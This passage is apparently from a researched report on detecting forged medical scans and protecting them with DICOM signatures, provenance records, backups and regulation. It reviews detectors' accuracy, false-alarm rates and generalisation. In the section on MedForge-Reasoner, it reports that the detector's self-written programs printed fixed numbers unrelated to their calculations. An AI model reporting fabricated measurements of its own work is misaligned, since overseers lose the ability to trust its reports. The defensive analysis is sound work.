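The researchers then modified Jekyll, without using MesoNet to guide the changes. Most of the changes they tried did not get past the detector, but one did. On X-rays from that version, MesoNet's accuracy fell to 56.8%, and on retinal photographs it fell to 83.4%. (The paper's text gives 55.6% for X-rays, but its results table gives 56.8%, which is what you get if MesoNet passed all 443 genuine X-rays and caught 22 of the 375 fakes.)

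MesoNet's accuracy on the X-rays overstates how well it detected fakes. It caught only 6% of the new ones, and a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 54% on that test set, because slightly more than half of the images were genuine. Retraining MesoNet on the new fakes might have restored its accuracy, but a hospital would need samples from the attacker's new generator to retrain it.

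The other detector was trained only on genuine images, which is more realistic for a hospital that has never experienced an attack. It measured the colour statistics of 232 genuine photographs of proliferative retinopathy, set a boundary around them, and flagged any photograph that fell outside it. Its accuracy on 700 genuine and 703 translated photographs was 60.1%.

The paper lists this detector's precision (the share of its flags that were right) as 29% and its recall (the share of fakes it caught) as 77%. These figures appear to be swapped. Catching 77% of the fakes with 29% precision would require about 1,300 false alarms, but there were only 700 genuine photographs. With the figures reversed, the accuracy comes to exactly 60.1%. So the detector probably caught 29% of the fakes and flagged about 9% of the genuine photographs.

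### Generators the detector hasn't seen

More recent studies test this weakness directly, by holding back some generators until the test.

Li and colleagues built a detector called DSKI for MedForensics, their collection of genuine and synthetic images. DSKI starts from CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP's features mostly describe what a picture shows, so the researchers added small trainable modules for texture and pixel noise. DSKI also compares each new image with 16 genuine and 16 synthetic examples, and shifts its answer towards the labels of the most similar ones.

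DSKI averaged 91.6% accuracy across six kinds of medical image, ranging from 83.4% on X-rays to 98.9% on ultrasound. A radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist judged some of the images from their own fields and scored between 69% and 74%, while DSKI scored between 90% and 96%. This comparison is rough because it included only one specialist per field. The test is also limited because its fakes came from the same twelve generators as the training fakes.

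The researchers tested DSKI on 1,000 synthetic retinal images from an unfamiliar generator and 1,000 genuine ones. Its accuracy was 86.6%, and adding a few of the new images to its bank of examples raised that by 2.1 points without retraining. This is a practical way to update a detector. But because all of MedForensics' fakes are synthetic, the results don't show how well DSKI would detect a real scan that someone had altered in one place.

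CTForensics tests detectors on unfamiliar generators more systematically. It has 75,990 CT slices, 46,000 for training and 29,990 for testing, and half of each set is genuine. A single GAN made all the training fakes. Ten generators made the test fakes, and nine of them were not used in training. Two of those nine, CT-GAN and a version of Stable Diffusion, added or removed tumours in existing scans.

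The CTForensics detector averaged 96.0% across the ten generators. It scored 91.1% on Stable Diffusion's slices and 89.8% on CT-GAN's. Its lowest score was 80.8%, on MedSyn, which makes CT scans from written descriptions. Older detectors were much less consistent. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was almost perfect on the GAN used for training but scored exactly 50% on four of the other generators, no better than guessing.

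Even on MedSyn, the new detector gave nearly all the fakes higher scores than nearly all the genuine slices. Its errors came mainly from the fixed cut-off of 0.5, which was wrong for that generator. In principle a better cut-off would fix this, but a hospital can't tune the cut-off to a generator it doesn't know about.

The genuine slices all came from the CT-RATE collection, while the slices altered by CT-GAN and Stable Diffusion came from another research dataset. The detector may therefore have partly learned to distinguish CT-RATE slices from other slices. The test includes no genuine scans from other collections, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag them as altered.

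### Finding a small edit in a whole CT scan

An attack like CT-GAN's changes a few cubic centimetres of a scan with hundreds of slices, so a detector that summarises the whole scan at once may miss it. Pontorno and colleagues designed HexMIL to narrow the search in two stages.

HexMIL cuts each slice into small overlapping patches, and a neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers, $h_n$. The model then gives each patch a weight, $\alpha_n$, according to how much it matters to the decision, and adds the patches together:

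$$\phi=\sum_n \alpha_n h_n,\qquad \sum_n \alpha_n=1.$$

The result, $\phi$, summarizes the slice, with more weight given to suspicious patches. HexMIL then combines the 32 slices in a block in the same way to decide whether someone has altered the block. Multiplying the patch weights by the slice weights gives a three-dimensional map of the areas that most influenced the answer.

The researchers trained HexMIL on fakes from one generator at a time and tested it on fakes from the others. They used scans from CT-GAN and from the three generators in M3Dsynth, the collection by Zingarini and colleagues. HexMIL's average AUC over the twelve combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best of the other detectors. Networks that processed the scan as a single 3D object or as a video averaged at most 0.73. The most heavily weighted point on HexMIL's map fell inside the altered region 71% of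 the time, which would give a radiologist a place to start looking.

Performance varied with the source of the fakes. The AUC averaged about 0.96 when the training and test fakes both came from M3Dsynth, and 0.88 when one of the two sets came from the CT-GAN collection. This supports the suspicion that detectors trained on M3Dsynth are partly detecting its rescaling and blending steps, although CT-GAN's edits may simply be harder to detect.

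HexMIL is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a long scan, because it scores each block of 32 slices separately and uses the highest score for the whole scan. If the false alarm rate for a single block were 1%, and errors in different blocks were independent, a 600-slice scan with 19 blocks would have a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. Pontorno and colleagues also point out that a block boundary could cut through an altered region. All their scans came from the same public lung collection, and they have not yet tested HexMIL on data from other hospitals or other parts of the body.

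### A detector that locates the edit before judging

Chen and colleagues built MedForge-Reasoner, a vision-language model, to give reasons that a doctor could check. It must first output a box around the suspicious area, then describe the evidence, and finally classify the image as real or fake. Many other models that explain their answers decide first and write the explanation afterwards, so the explanation may have little to do with the decision.

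The researchers trained the detector on 50,000 images from MedForge-90K with written explanations, then on 10,000 more, rewarding it for a correct verdict, the expected structure and a box that covered the real edit. It was 99.2% accurate on about 30,000 other images from the collection, compared with 91.6% for the strongest competing detector.

They also trained a version without fakes from four of the ten editors, including GPT-Image and Nano Banana. Its accuracy was 93.9% on a test that included fakes from all ten. If it caught fakes from the other six as reliably as before, it must have caught about 87% of those from the four left out of training. It also wrongly flagged 7.1% of the genuine images, up from 0.8%. Leaving added lesions out of training had a milder effect. The version that learned only from removed lesions caught 93.4% of the added ones in the test.

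The boxes were rough, with an average overlap with the true region of 0.31, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover together. A box that contained the whole edit would get that score if it were about three times as large as the edit. The training encouraged oversized boxes because the reward depended on how much of the edit the box covered and didn't penalise extra area.

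Locating the edit did not make the verdicts more accurate either. A version that answered only "real" or "fake" scored 99.4%. Locating the edit did improve the explanations, which an AI judge scored 90 out of 100 with the boxes and 54 without them. But another AI model had written the explanations used in training, and a second AI judge gave the full system only 74. A study with doctors would be better evidence that the explanations are useful.

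### The same detector on genuine scans

The 99.2% figure looks much less reliable after a later paper by two of the same researchers. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) retested MedForge-Reasoner and found that it wrongly flagged 40% of 100 genuine scans in one test and 46% of 1,000 in another. After they distorted the images to imitate resizing, printing and rescanning, and screen capture, it flagged 78%.

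The paper doesn't reconcile this with the earlier result. The 1,000 genuine scans were undistorted and came from the same held-out part of MedForge-90K on which the detector had previously passed 99% of genuine images. An independent test also found a high false alarm rate. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) ran MedForge-Reasoner on 300 genuine chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health collection, and it classified 178 as fake.

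Chen and Feng tried to reduce the false alarms without retraining the model. In each of 20 rounds, the detector examined 40 new images with known answers. It then reviewed its mistakes and wrote short notes to itself and small programs to measure image features. The system kept a change only if accuracy held up on separate images. The table gives the results of the best-tested set-up.

| Images | Version | Genuine images passed | Fakes caught | Accuracy |
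|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | Original | 53.8% | 99.2% | 76.5% |
| Undistorted | Self-improved | 89.3% | 86.4% | 87.9% |
| Distorted | Original | 22.1% | 95.9% | 59.0% |
| Distorted | Self-improved | 58.8% | 82.2% | 70.5% |

(The original version's figures for fakes follow from the other two columns, because half of the images were fake.)

Overall accuracy improved, but the detector missed far more fakes than before. It still flagged 11% of undistorted genuine scans and 41% of distorted ones. The gain also varied with the training images. In a smaller test, one run raised accuracy from 79.5% to 86.5%, while a repeat with different training images reached only 81.5%.

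A plausible explanation from the detector isn't enough, because about a quarter of the programs it wrote printed fixed numbers unrelated to their calculations. One program reported for every image that the rib angles proved it was fake. Chen and Feng therefore compared each program's readings on known genuine and known fake images, and ignored readings that didn't separate the two.

### Another hospital, or a compressed file

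Shahriyar and colleagues studied in more detail how genuine images can set off false alarms. They imagined a research archive that screens incoming chest X-rays to reject synthetic ones. Their detector was a simple classifier on top of DINOv3, a general image model, and they trained it on 1,500 genuine X-rays from the National Institutes of Health collection and 1,500 synthetic ones from one diffusion model.

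To choose the cut-off, they scored another 3,000 genuine X-rays from the same collection. For a new image $x$ with suspicion score $s(x)$, they calculated

$$p(x)=\frac{1+k}{3001},$$

where $k$ is the number of those 3,000 images that scored at least as high as $x$. The detector flags the image if $p(x)$ is 0.05 or less, which means that at most 149 of the 3,000 looked as suspicious. This keeps the expected false alarm rate to 5% or below, provided that new genuine images resemble the 3,000.

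When that condition held, the detector worked well. It caught all 1,000 test images from the familiar generator and 4,677 of 5,000 from an unfamiliar one, and it wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine X-rays. The results were very different when the genuine images came from Open-I, an Indiana University collection, or when the researchers applied ordinary JPEG compression.

| Test | Genuine images flagged | Fakes caught (unfamiliar generator) |
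|---|---|---|
| Same collection, no compression | 110 of 2,297 (4.8%) | 4,677 of 5,000 (93.5%) |
| Open-I, same cut-off | 568 of 957 (59.4%) | Not applicable |
| JPEG compression, same cut-off | 820 of 1,000 (82.0%) | 987 of 1,000 (98.7%) |
| JPEG compression, new cut-off | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 486 of 1,000 (48.6%) |

Compression raised the scores of genuine and synthetic images alike, so the old cut-off flagged nearly everything. It also made the two groups' scores overlap, so a new cut-off chosen from compressed genuine X-rays fixed the false alarms but missed half of the fakes. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell from 0.987 to 0.841.

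Training on processed copies of the images raised the share of unfamiliar fakes caught by an average of 15 percentage points over 13 kinds of processing, with slightly fewer false alarms. Such training may also be why compression barely affected the CTForensics detector, which had trained on compressed and blurred slices. But that test was easier because it compressed only about half of the images.

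The Open-I result depended heavily on the detector's underlying model. A second version of the detector used features from MedGemma, a Google model trained on medical images. On the original collection, it performed almost identically to the first, catching 4,673 fakes and flagging 107 genuine X-rays. On Open-I, it flagged 152 of the 957 genuine X-rays, or 16%, compared with 59% for the first version. A hospital that compared the two versions only on the original collection would have had no reason to choose the second.

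A much cruder classifier, based on six pixel statistics, caught 56% of the unfamiliar fakes. So the synthetic and genuine images differed partly in basic properties such as brightness, and these properties can also differ between hospitals. A genuine scan could also contain the traces that a detector uses to identify fakes if the scanner sharpens its images with a generative model.

How realistic an image looks seems to matter less to a detector. Shahriyar and colleagues had an AI model pick the 20 best-looking X-rays out of 1,000 synthetic ones. Of these, 17 passed an automatic quality check, compared with 8 from a random selection. Only one of the 20 passed both the quality check and the detector, compared with two from the random selection. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the detector responds to fine statistical patterns rather than visible flaws.

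### How many of the flags would be right?

Suppose a hospital network ran this detector on 100,000 images and 1 in 10,000 was fake. That rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. At the detection rate in the first row of the table, the detector would catch about 9 of the 10 fakes. It would also flag 4.8% of the 99,990 genuine images, or about 4,800, so only about 1 flag in 500 would be correct. If a radiologist spent five minutes on each flag, checking them all would take about 400 hours.

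In general, if a share $q$ of the images are fake, and the detector catches a share $c$ of the fakes and has a false alarm rate $f$, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{qc}{qc+(1-q)f}.$$

The table applies this formula with $c$ = 93.5% and the two false alarm rates that Shahriyar and colleagues measured without compression.

| Share of images that are fake | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
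|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% | About 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59.4% | About 1 in 6,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | About 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.8% | About 2 in 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 59.4% | About 1 in 7 |

Even a better detector would be wrong about most of the images it flagged if fakes were rare. In its best published results, MedForge-Reasoner caught 99.2% of fakes and flagged 0.8% of genuine images. At those rates, if 1 image in 10,000 were fake, about 1 flag in 80 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be below 1 in 10,000. To show that a detector met that standard, researchers would need to run it on more than 30,000 genuine images without a false alarm. Shahriyar and colleagues had 2,297 in their main test, which was more than enough to measure a rate near 5%.

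These calculations probably flatter the detector, because the fakes in that study were synthetic, and altered images are likely to be harder to detect.

### Where a detector is still useful

The last two rows of the table are closer to the situation in a disputed insurance claim. If an insurer already has a reason to doubt a claim, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient's other records, the chance that the image is fake may be 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 10,000. About two in three flagged images would then be fake. A flag would justify asking for a repeat scan or an earlier one for comparison, which an insurer has time to do, but it wouldn't be enough to reject the claim.

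The false alarm rate still has to be low for the images in question. An insurer could check this by running the detector on undisputed images from the same clinic and machine, and use the results to set the cut-off. It should also ask for the original DICOM file, because claimants may send screenshots, printouts or compressed copies, on which detectors have performed worst. No published study appears to have measured how well any detector works on real insurance claims.

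A detector could also help a hospital that knows an intruder has reached its images. Suppose the intruder could have altered any of 10,000 scans. At a false alarm rate of 4.8%, the detector would flag roughly 480 genuine scans along with most of the altered ones, and staff could check the flagged scans first. They couldn't assume the rest were unaltered, so an extortionist would keep some leverage. A map like HexMIL's would help staff check faster by showing where in each scan to look.

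Wrongly rejecting a genuine image does less harm in a research archive than in a hospital, but the lost images add up. When Shahriyar and colleagues combined their detector with the automatic quality check, the combination rejected 29% of the genuine X-rays and still let through 152 of the 5,000 synthetic ones from the unfamiliar generator. They recommend that archives keep a separate record of where each image came from, because a detector can't establish that an examination took place.

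A detector also can't determine whose body an image shows. The X-rays that O'Lear submitted repeatedly were genuine, so they contained no alterations to detect. The same would be true of a stranger's diseased X-ray filed under the victim's name.

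## Can signatures, provenance records and rules protect the images?

A digital signature can reveal any change made to a scan after the scanner signs it, however realistic the altered image looks. The DICOM standard has included signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020). But the standard leaves signing optional, and no published survey appears to show how many hospitals sign their scans in 2026. The main US and EU rules call for hospitals or manufacturers to guard against altered data, but they don't specifically require signed images.

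### How a signature exposes one changed pixel

To sign an image under the DICOM standard, the scanner calculates a hash, which is a short number derived from the file, and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone who needs to check the scanner's images can have the matching public key. The viewer recalculates the hash from the image it received and compares it with the hash in the signature, as LEADTOOLS's developer guide *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures* explains.

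Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness values of 12, 40, 41 and 81. A toy hash could start at 0 and, for each pixel, multiply the running total by 5, add the pixel's value, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The running total goes 12, 1, 13, 14, so the hash $h$ is 14.

The current DICOM standard uses a signature method called RSA. Leaving out some padding that real systems add, the scanner's signature $s$ and the viewer's check are

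$$s=h^d \bmod n,\qquad h=s^e \bmod n,$$

where $d$ is the private key, $e$ and $n$ form the public key, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. With $n=33$, $d=7$ and $e=3$, the signature for 14 is 20. The viewer calculates 20³ = 8,000, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 14, which matches the hash of the image.

Suppose an attacker changes the third pixel from 41 to 42. The running total becomes 12, 1, 14, 19, so the viewer gets a hash of 19 from the image but still gets 14 from the signature. The attacker could fix the mismatch only by signing the new image, which requires the private key.

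With numbers this small, the attacker could try all 33 possible signatures. Real systems use numbers far too large for that. SHA-256, one of the hash functions in the standard, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and the $n$ in a secure RSA key today is more than 600 digits long.

The check doesn't depend on what the image shows, so it works equally well whether an attacker has added a tumour, erased one or made an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training protects only partly against such perturbations. Unlike detectors, the check doesn't become less accurate on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

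### What the DICOM standard provides

The signature most relevant to a translation attack is the creator signature, which the scanner adds when it makes the file. In DICOM (2024), it is meant to let a viewer verify that the pixels haven't changed since then. It must cover the pixels, the numbers that identify the image and the examination, and any details in the file about the equipment and the time of creation.

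A digital signature on a medical image doesn't have to cover the patient's name or ID number. This lets a clerk correct a misspelt name without breaking the signature, but it also lets an attacker put the victim's name on another person's X-ray that shows disease. A hospital could prevent this by having the scanner sign the patient's details too, which the DICOM standard allows. It could also compare the signed examination number with its own record of who had that examination.

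The standard also lets the technician or doctor who approves an image sign it. DICOM (2026) lets each site choose how to identify that person, for example through a login or a smart card. In its press release on synthetic X-rays, RSNA similarly recommends that the scanner automatically attach a signature linked to the technologist when it captures the image. DICOM has a separate type of signature for written reports, which an attacker with access to the PACS might otherwise edit.

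DICOM (2026) still allows MD5 and SHA-1, two outdated hash functions for which researchers have created pairs of files with the same hash. That would help a dishonest clinic that could prepare both files before the scanner signed one. It would help an intruder much less, because the intruder has to match the hash of a scan that is already signed.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) have drafted a revision for the DICOM committee, *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, which had its first reading in March 2026. It would add signature types that use more modern methods and exclude both functions. But products could keep signing under the old rules, and signing would stay optional.

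### Why signing is not routine

The draft also contains indirect evidence that few hospitals sign their scans. To check a signature, a viewer needs a certificate, an electronic document that identifies the owner of a public key. The standard's signatures use a certificate format from 1993, which Zhang and colleagues say most certificate issuers, systems and software libraries no longer support. If hospitals routinely signed scans, they would presumably have run into this problem constantly, and the committee would have fixed it years ago.

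Old equipment slows any change. Hardner (2026) quotes an industry source, Giannikopoulos, who says that scanners last seven to ten years on average and that some are about 20 years old. If a hospital replaces a tenth of its scanners each year, buys only ones that sign their images from now on, and can't update the old ones, half of its scanners will still produce unsigned images after five years.

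During those years an attacker could delete the signature from an altered scan, and it would look like an image from an older machine. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* reports the radiologist Benoît Desjardins's advice that receiving systems routinely check signatures and warn users when one is missing or fails. In a hospital where half the scanners can't sign, staff would soon learn to ignore such warnings. The hospital would do better to keep a list of the machines that sign, and to warn staff only when an unsigned image is supposed to have come from one of them.

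Someone also has to manage the keys. Engineers typically load a scanner's private key when they install or service the machine, and each site sets its own policy for issuing certificates. This can work within one hospital, but a doctor who receives a scan from another hospital needs a reason to trust that hospital's certificate. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* (2007) attributed the slow adoption of signatures to the lack of a widely used system for establishing this trust.

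Certificates expire too, while hospitals may keep scans for decades. To verify an old signature, a viewer must confirm that the scanner signed while its certificate was valid. A certified timestamp from an outside service can prove this, but the standard makes timestamps optional. Without one, the only evidence of when the scan was signed is the date the signing system wrote in the file. Under the March draft, a product could also meet the new rules without being able to check signatures made under the old ones.

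Ordinary processing can also break a signature. JPEG compression, for instance, usually changes pixel values slightly, so a hash check fails just as it would after an attack. Some compressed formats also let software divide the pixel data into different chunks, which Zhang and colleagues note can invalidate the signature even when the picture stays the same.

The DICOM standard gives archives two ways to handle signed scans. Under the stricter "bit-preserving" profile, the archive must pass on every field exactly as it arrived. Under the looser option, the archive may make small format changes, such as writing a number differently. It then removes any signature that the changes may have broken and signs the data it verified on arrival. The viewer now relies on the archive's signature rather than the scanner's, so an intruder who gained control of the archive and its key could sign altered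 scans.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature protects an image only from the moment of signing. HHS lists the scanner's workstation as a place where an attacker could alter images, and an image altered there before signing would carry a valid signature. In Mirsky and colleagues' hospital test, however, the researchers intercepted scans after they had left the workstation. A creator signature would have revealed any change made at that point, provided the radiologist's software checked it. HHS warns administrators to confirm that viewing software verifies signatures and that the certificates are valid.

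A signature can't prove that the right person was in the scanner either. If a technologist selects the wrong name from a list, or an insurance claimant sends a sick friend to the appointment, the scanner will produce an authentic image of the wrong person.

Old scans are another gap. Most archives presumably contain many unsigned images, and a missing signature is not evidence for or against tampering. A hospital could sign its whole archive now, but a new signature on a 2019 scan would show only that nobody had changed the scan since it was signed.

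Clinics that alter their own images are the hardest to stop, because they control the scanner and perhaps the signing key. Signatures would still have made O'Lear's fraud harder. O'Lear passed off one X-ray as several, but a signed file has a fixed identification number and usually a fixed creation time. An insurer that required signed originals would have noticed the same number twice, and O'Lear couldn't have changed it without invalidating the signature.

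### Encryption in transit and in storage

Encryption is recommended much more often than signing, but it mainly keeps images private. Eichelberg and colleagues explain that hospitals can encrypt data in transit or in storage, but that a program must decrypt it to use it. The PACS decrypts images for anyone logged in as an authorised user, so an intruder with a stolen password sees ordinary images.

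A properly encrypted connection protects images from tampering in transit. The DICOM standard includes optional ways for two systems to confirm each other's identity and detect changes to messages between them, which would stop an attacker who can only intercept traffic. But this protection ends when the message arrives, and the standard assumes that each system has already secured its own environment. A signature, by contrast, stays with the file, so a viewer can check it years later.

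Many hospitals have not taken even this step. *Medico-legal considerations in post-mortem imaging data* (2026) cites a review that lists unencrypted DICOM transfers among the common weaknesses of imaging networks. Thousands of imaging servers are still open to the internet.

Limiting who can change images matters at least as much as encrypting them. PACS have historically been weak at this. Eichelberg and colleagues report that until 2004 the DICOM standard had no way for a workstation to send the server the identity of the user requesting an image. A radiologist needs to view scans but rarely needs to overwrite them, so a hospital can restrict overwriting to a few accounts and log every instance.

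### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels. In a simple version, the scanner replaces the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness with a digit from a secret pattern. An attacker who regenerates part of the image destroys the pattern there. Software can then map the damaged area, whereas a signature shows only that something in the file has changed.

HHS warns that watermarks add noise that may harm medical analysis. In this example the noise is slight, because about half the pixels already end in the correct digit and the rest change by one grey level. Ma and colleagues cut classifiers' accuracy to almost nothing with changes of about that size, but they calculated each change to do the most damage. A pattern chosen without regard to the classifier should do far less harm, although a developer would still need to test this.

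HHS's references include a 2010 reversible watermarking method by Liew and colleagues, which lets software restore the original pixels after the check. The doctor then sees the image without the watermark's noise, provided their software supports the method.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which changes the watermark should survive. Compression would destroy the simple pattern above and cause false alarms. A sturdier watermark could survive compression, but it might also survive a small edit and so fail to reveal the edit. It is better suited to recording whose image it is, which is how RSNA describes the invisible watermarks it recommends.

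Some AI companies watermark the images their tools generate, as Google does with Nano Banana. A watermark can expose a careless fraudster, but it can't protect a hospital from someone who uses a tool that doesn't add one.

### Provenance records

A provenance record can handle legitimate processing better than a single signature because it lists each change and who made it. The best-known format, Content Credentials, attaches a signed history to a file. It comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

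The scanner would sign the original X-ray. If the archive later compressed the image, it would sign the new version and a statement that it had compressed that original. A doctor who opened the compressed image could see why it no longer matched the scanner's signature. An intruder who controlled the archive could still make a false entry, such as recording a translation as compression. If the hospital kept the original elsewhere, an investigator could compress it again and check whether the result matched the archived image.

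Shahriyar and colleagues built a small registry to show how such records could work in a research archive. It records whether outside evidence of a real examination is verified, unsupported or unknown, separately from any judgement about the pixels. It also records whether the submitter offers the image as a patient's examination or as synthetic training data.

They tested the registry on eight X-rays, submitted with 24 combinations of claims and purposes. It rejected every unsupported claim that an image came from a real examination, and it accepted synthetic images that the submitter had declared as training data. With verified records alone, the archive accepted all four genuine examinations. When the researchers added a quality check and a detector, both of which examine the pixels, it accepted only two.

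Records can also get lost when images move between archives. In one test, the imported files were missing their verification details. A permissive import program still treated the images as trusted, while one that checked hashes marked them as unknown. Marking images as unknown when their records are missing is a good rule for hospitals too.

These tests covered the registry's rules, not its security. The researchers supplied the verified status themselves, and they did not connect the registry to a PACS or use C2PA signing. C2PA also can't confirm that a scanner's output was genuine or that the technologist scanned the right person, because the first entry in the provenance history has the same limits as any other signature.

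### Earlier scans and backup copies

A doctor can check a suspicious image without cryptography by comparing it with the patient's earlier scans. This should expose a stranger's X-ray or a synthetic one. But attacks that preserve the patient's identity are designed to pass this check, and a recognition network still matched most of Jekyll's translated images to the right patient.

The doctor therefore has to look at the disease as well as the anatomy. A heart that was normal last month and is now greatly enlarged should be scanned again, even if the ribs match. This check works poorly for diseases that can appear suddenly, such as a collapsed lung.

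Backup copies allow a more exact comparison. Eichelberg and colleagues repeat the standard advice to back up systems at least daily and keep some copies offline, mainly so that hospitals can recover from ransomware. The copies would also help if an extortionist claimed to have altered some of 10,000 scans. The hospital could hash each stored image and its backup, then investigate any file whose hashes differed. This would be far quicker than having radiologists check hundreds of false alarms from a detector, and it would work even if the hospital had never signed its images.

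But a backup only helps if it was made before the attack. If an attacker swaps a scan minutes after the patient leaves the room, that night's backup will contain the altered version. Backups therefore work best for old scans, and signatures are most useful for new ones.

### What the law requires

HHS observed in 2019 that healthcare policies often focus on keeping data private and neglect keeping it intact and available. The US rules do cover alteration of data, but in general terms.

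The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and other healthcare providers that handle records electronically to protect them from improper alteration or destruction. It also calls for an electronic way, such as a digital signature, to confirm that nobody has altered the records without permission, but an organisation can skip this if it documents why it isn't reasonable in its circumstances. In January 2025 the health department proposed removing most of that discretion and making encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent a hospital from accepting an altered image from someone with a valid login.

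The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance for manufacturers on cybersecurity in medical devices recommends that a device verify that incoming data hasn't changed in transit or in storage. This is more relevant to translation attacks, because a diagnostic classifier that did so would check a scan for changes before analyzing it. But the guidance concerns applications to sell new devices, so it does little about scanners already in use. If those scanners don't sign their images, the classifier has no signature to check.

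Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit about hostile inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include many diagnostic classifiers, to resist attacks, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. That clearly covers adversarial perturbations, but whether it covers a good translation is less clear, because the classifier reads the translated image correctly. A broader passage about outsiders who try to alter a system's output might apply, but the classifier's manufacturer usually has no control over the hospital's PACS.

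These duties weren't yet binding on medical devices in 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their start date for August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

### What the radiology societies advise

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have issued two relevant documents. One is a white paper from August 2025, which speakers at SIIM's 2026 meeting presented as "new guidelines." AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that it is meant to replace guidance from 2019. According to Keen, the speakers at the meeting concentrated on preventing intrusions and keeping a department running when its systems are down. One speaker also warned against loading patients' discs directly into hospital systems, because of malware, not false images.

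Of the white paper's main points, the recommendation on AI and cloud storage comes closest to addressing falsified images. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance* summarises it as encryption, vendor compliance and "monitoring for adversarial threats".

The second document is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college's council approved in 2026. It recommends encrypting data in transit and in storage, limiting access to approved networks and users, and keeping logs that staff can audit. It also makes IT staff responsible for sending images to AI software correctly and securely. But it doesn't discuss falsified images or recommend verifying that images are authentic, and it isn't a legal standard of care.

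Some of its other advice could help indirectly. It encourages manufacturers to explain why their software rejects an image, such as poor quality or an unsupported format, and a failed signature would fit well among those reasons. It also suggests tracking how often doctors override the software. A run of overrides might reveal altered images that fool only the classifier, but if a translated image also fooled the doctor, the doctor would have no reason to override the software.

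Neither society can make manufacturers add signatures, and the DICOM standard leaves security policy to the organisations that use it. Hospitals have more direct influence as customers, because they could refuse to buy scanners that don't sign images or viewers that don't check the signatures. However, a hospital that did this alone would still receive unsigned scans from elsewhere.
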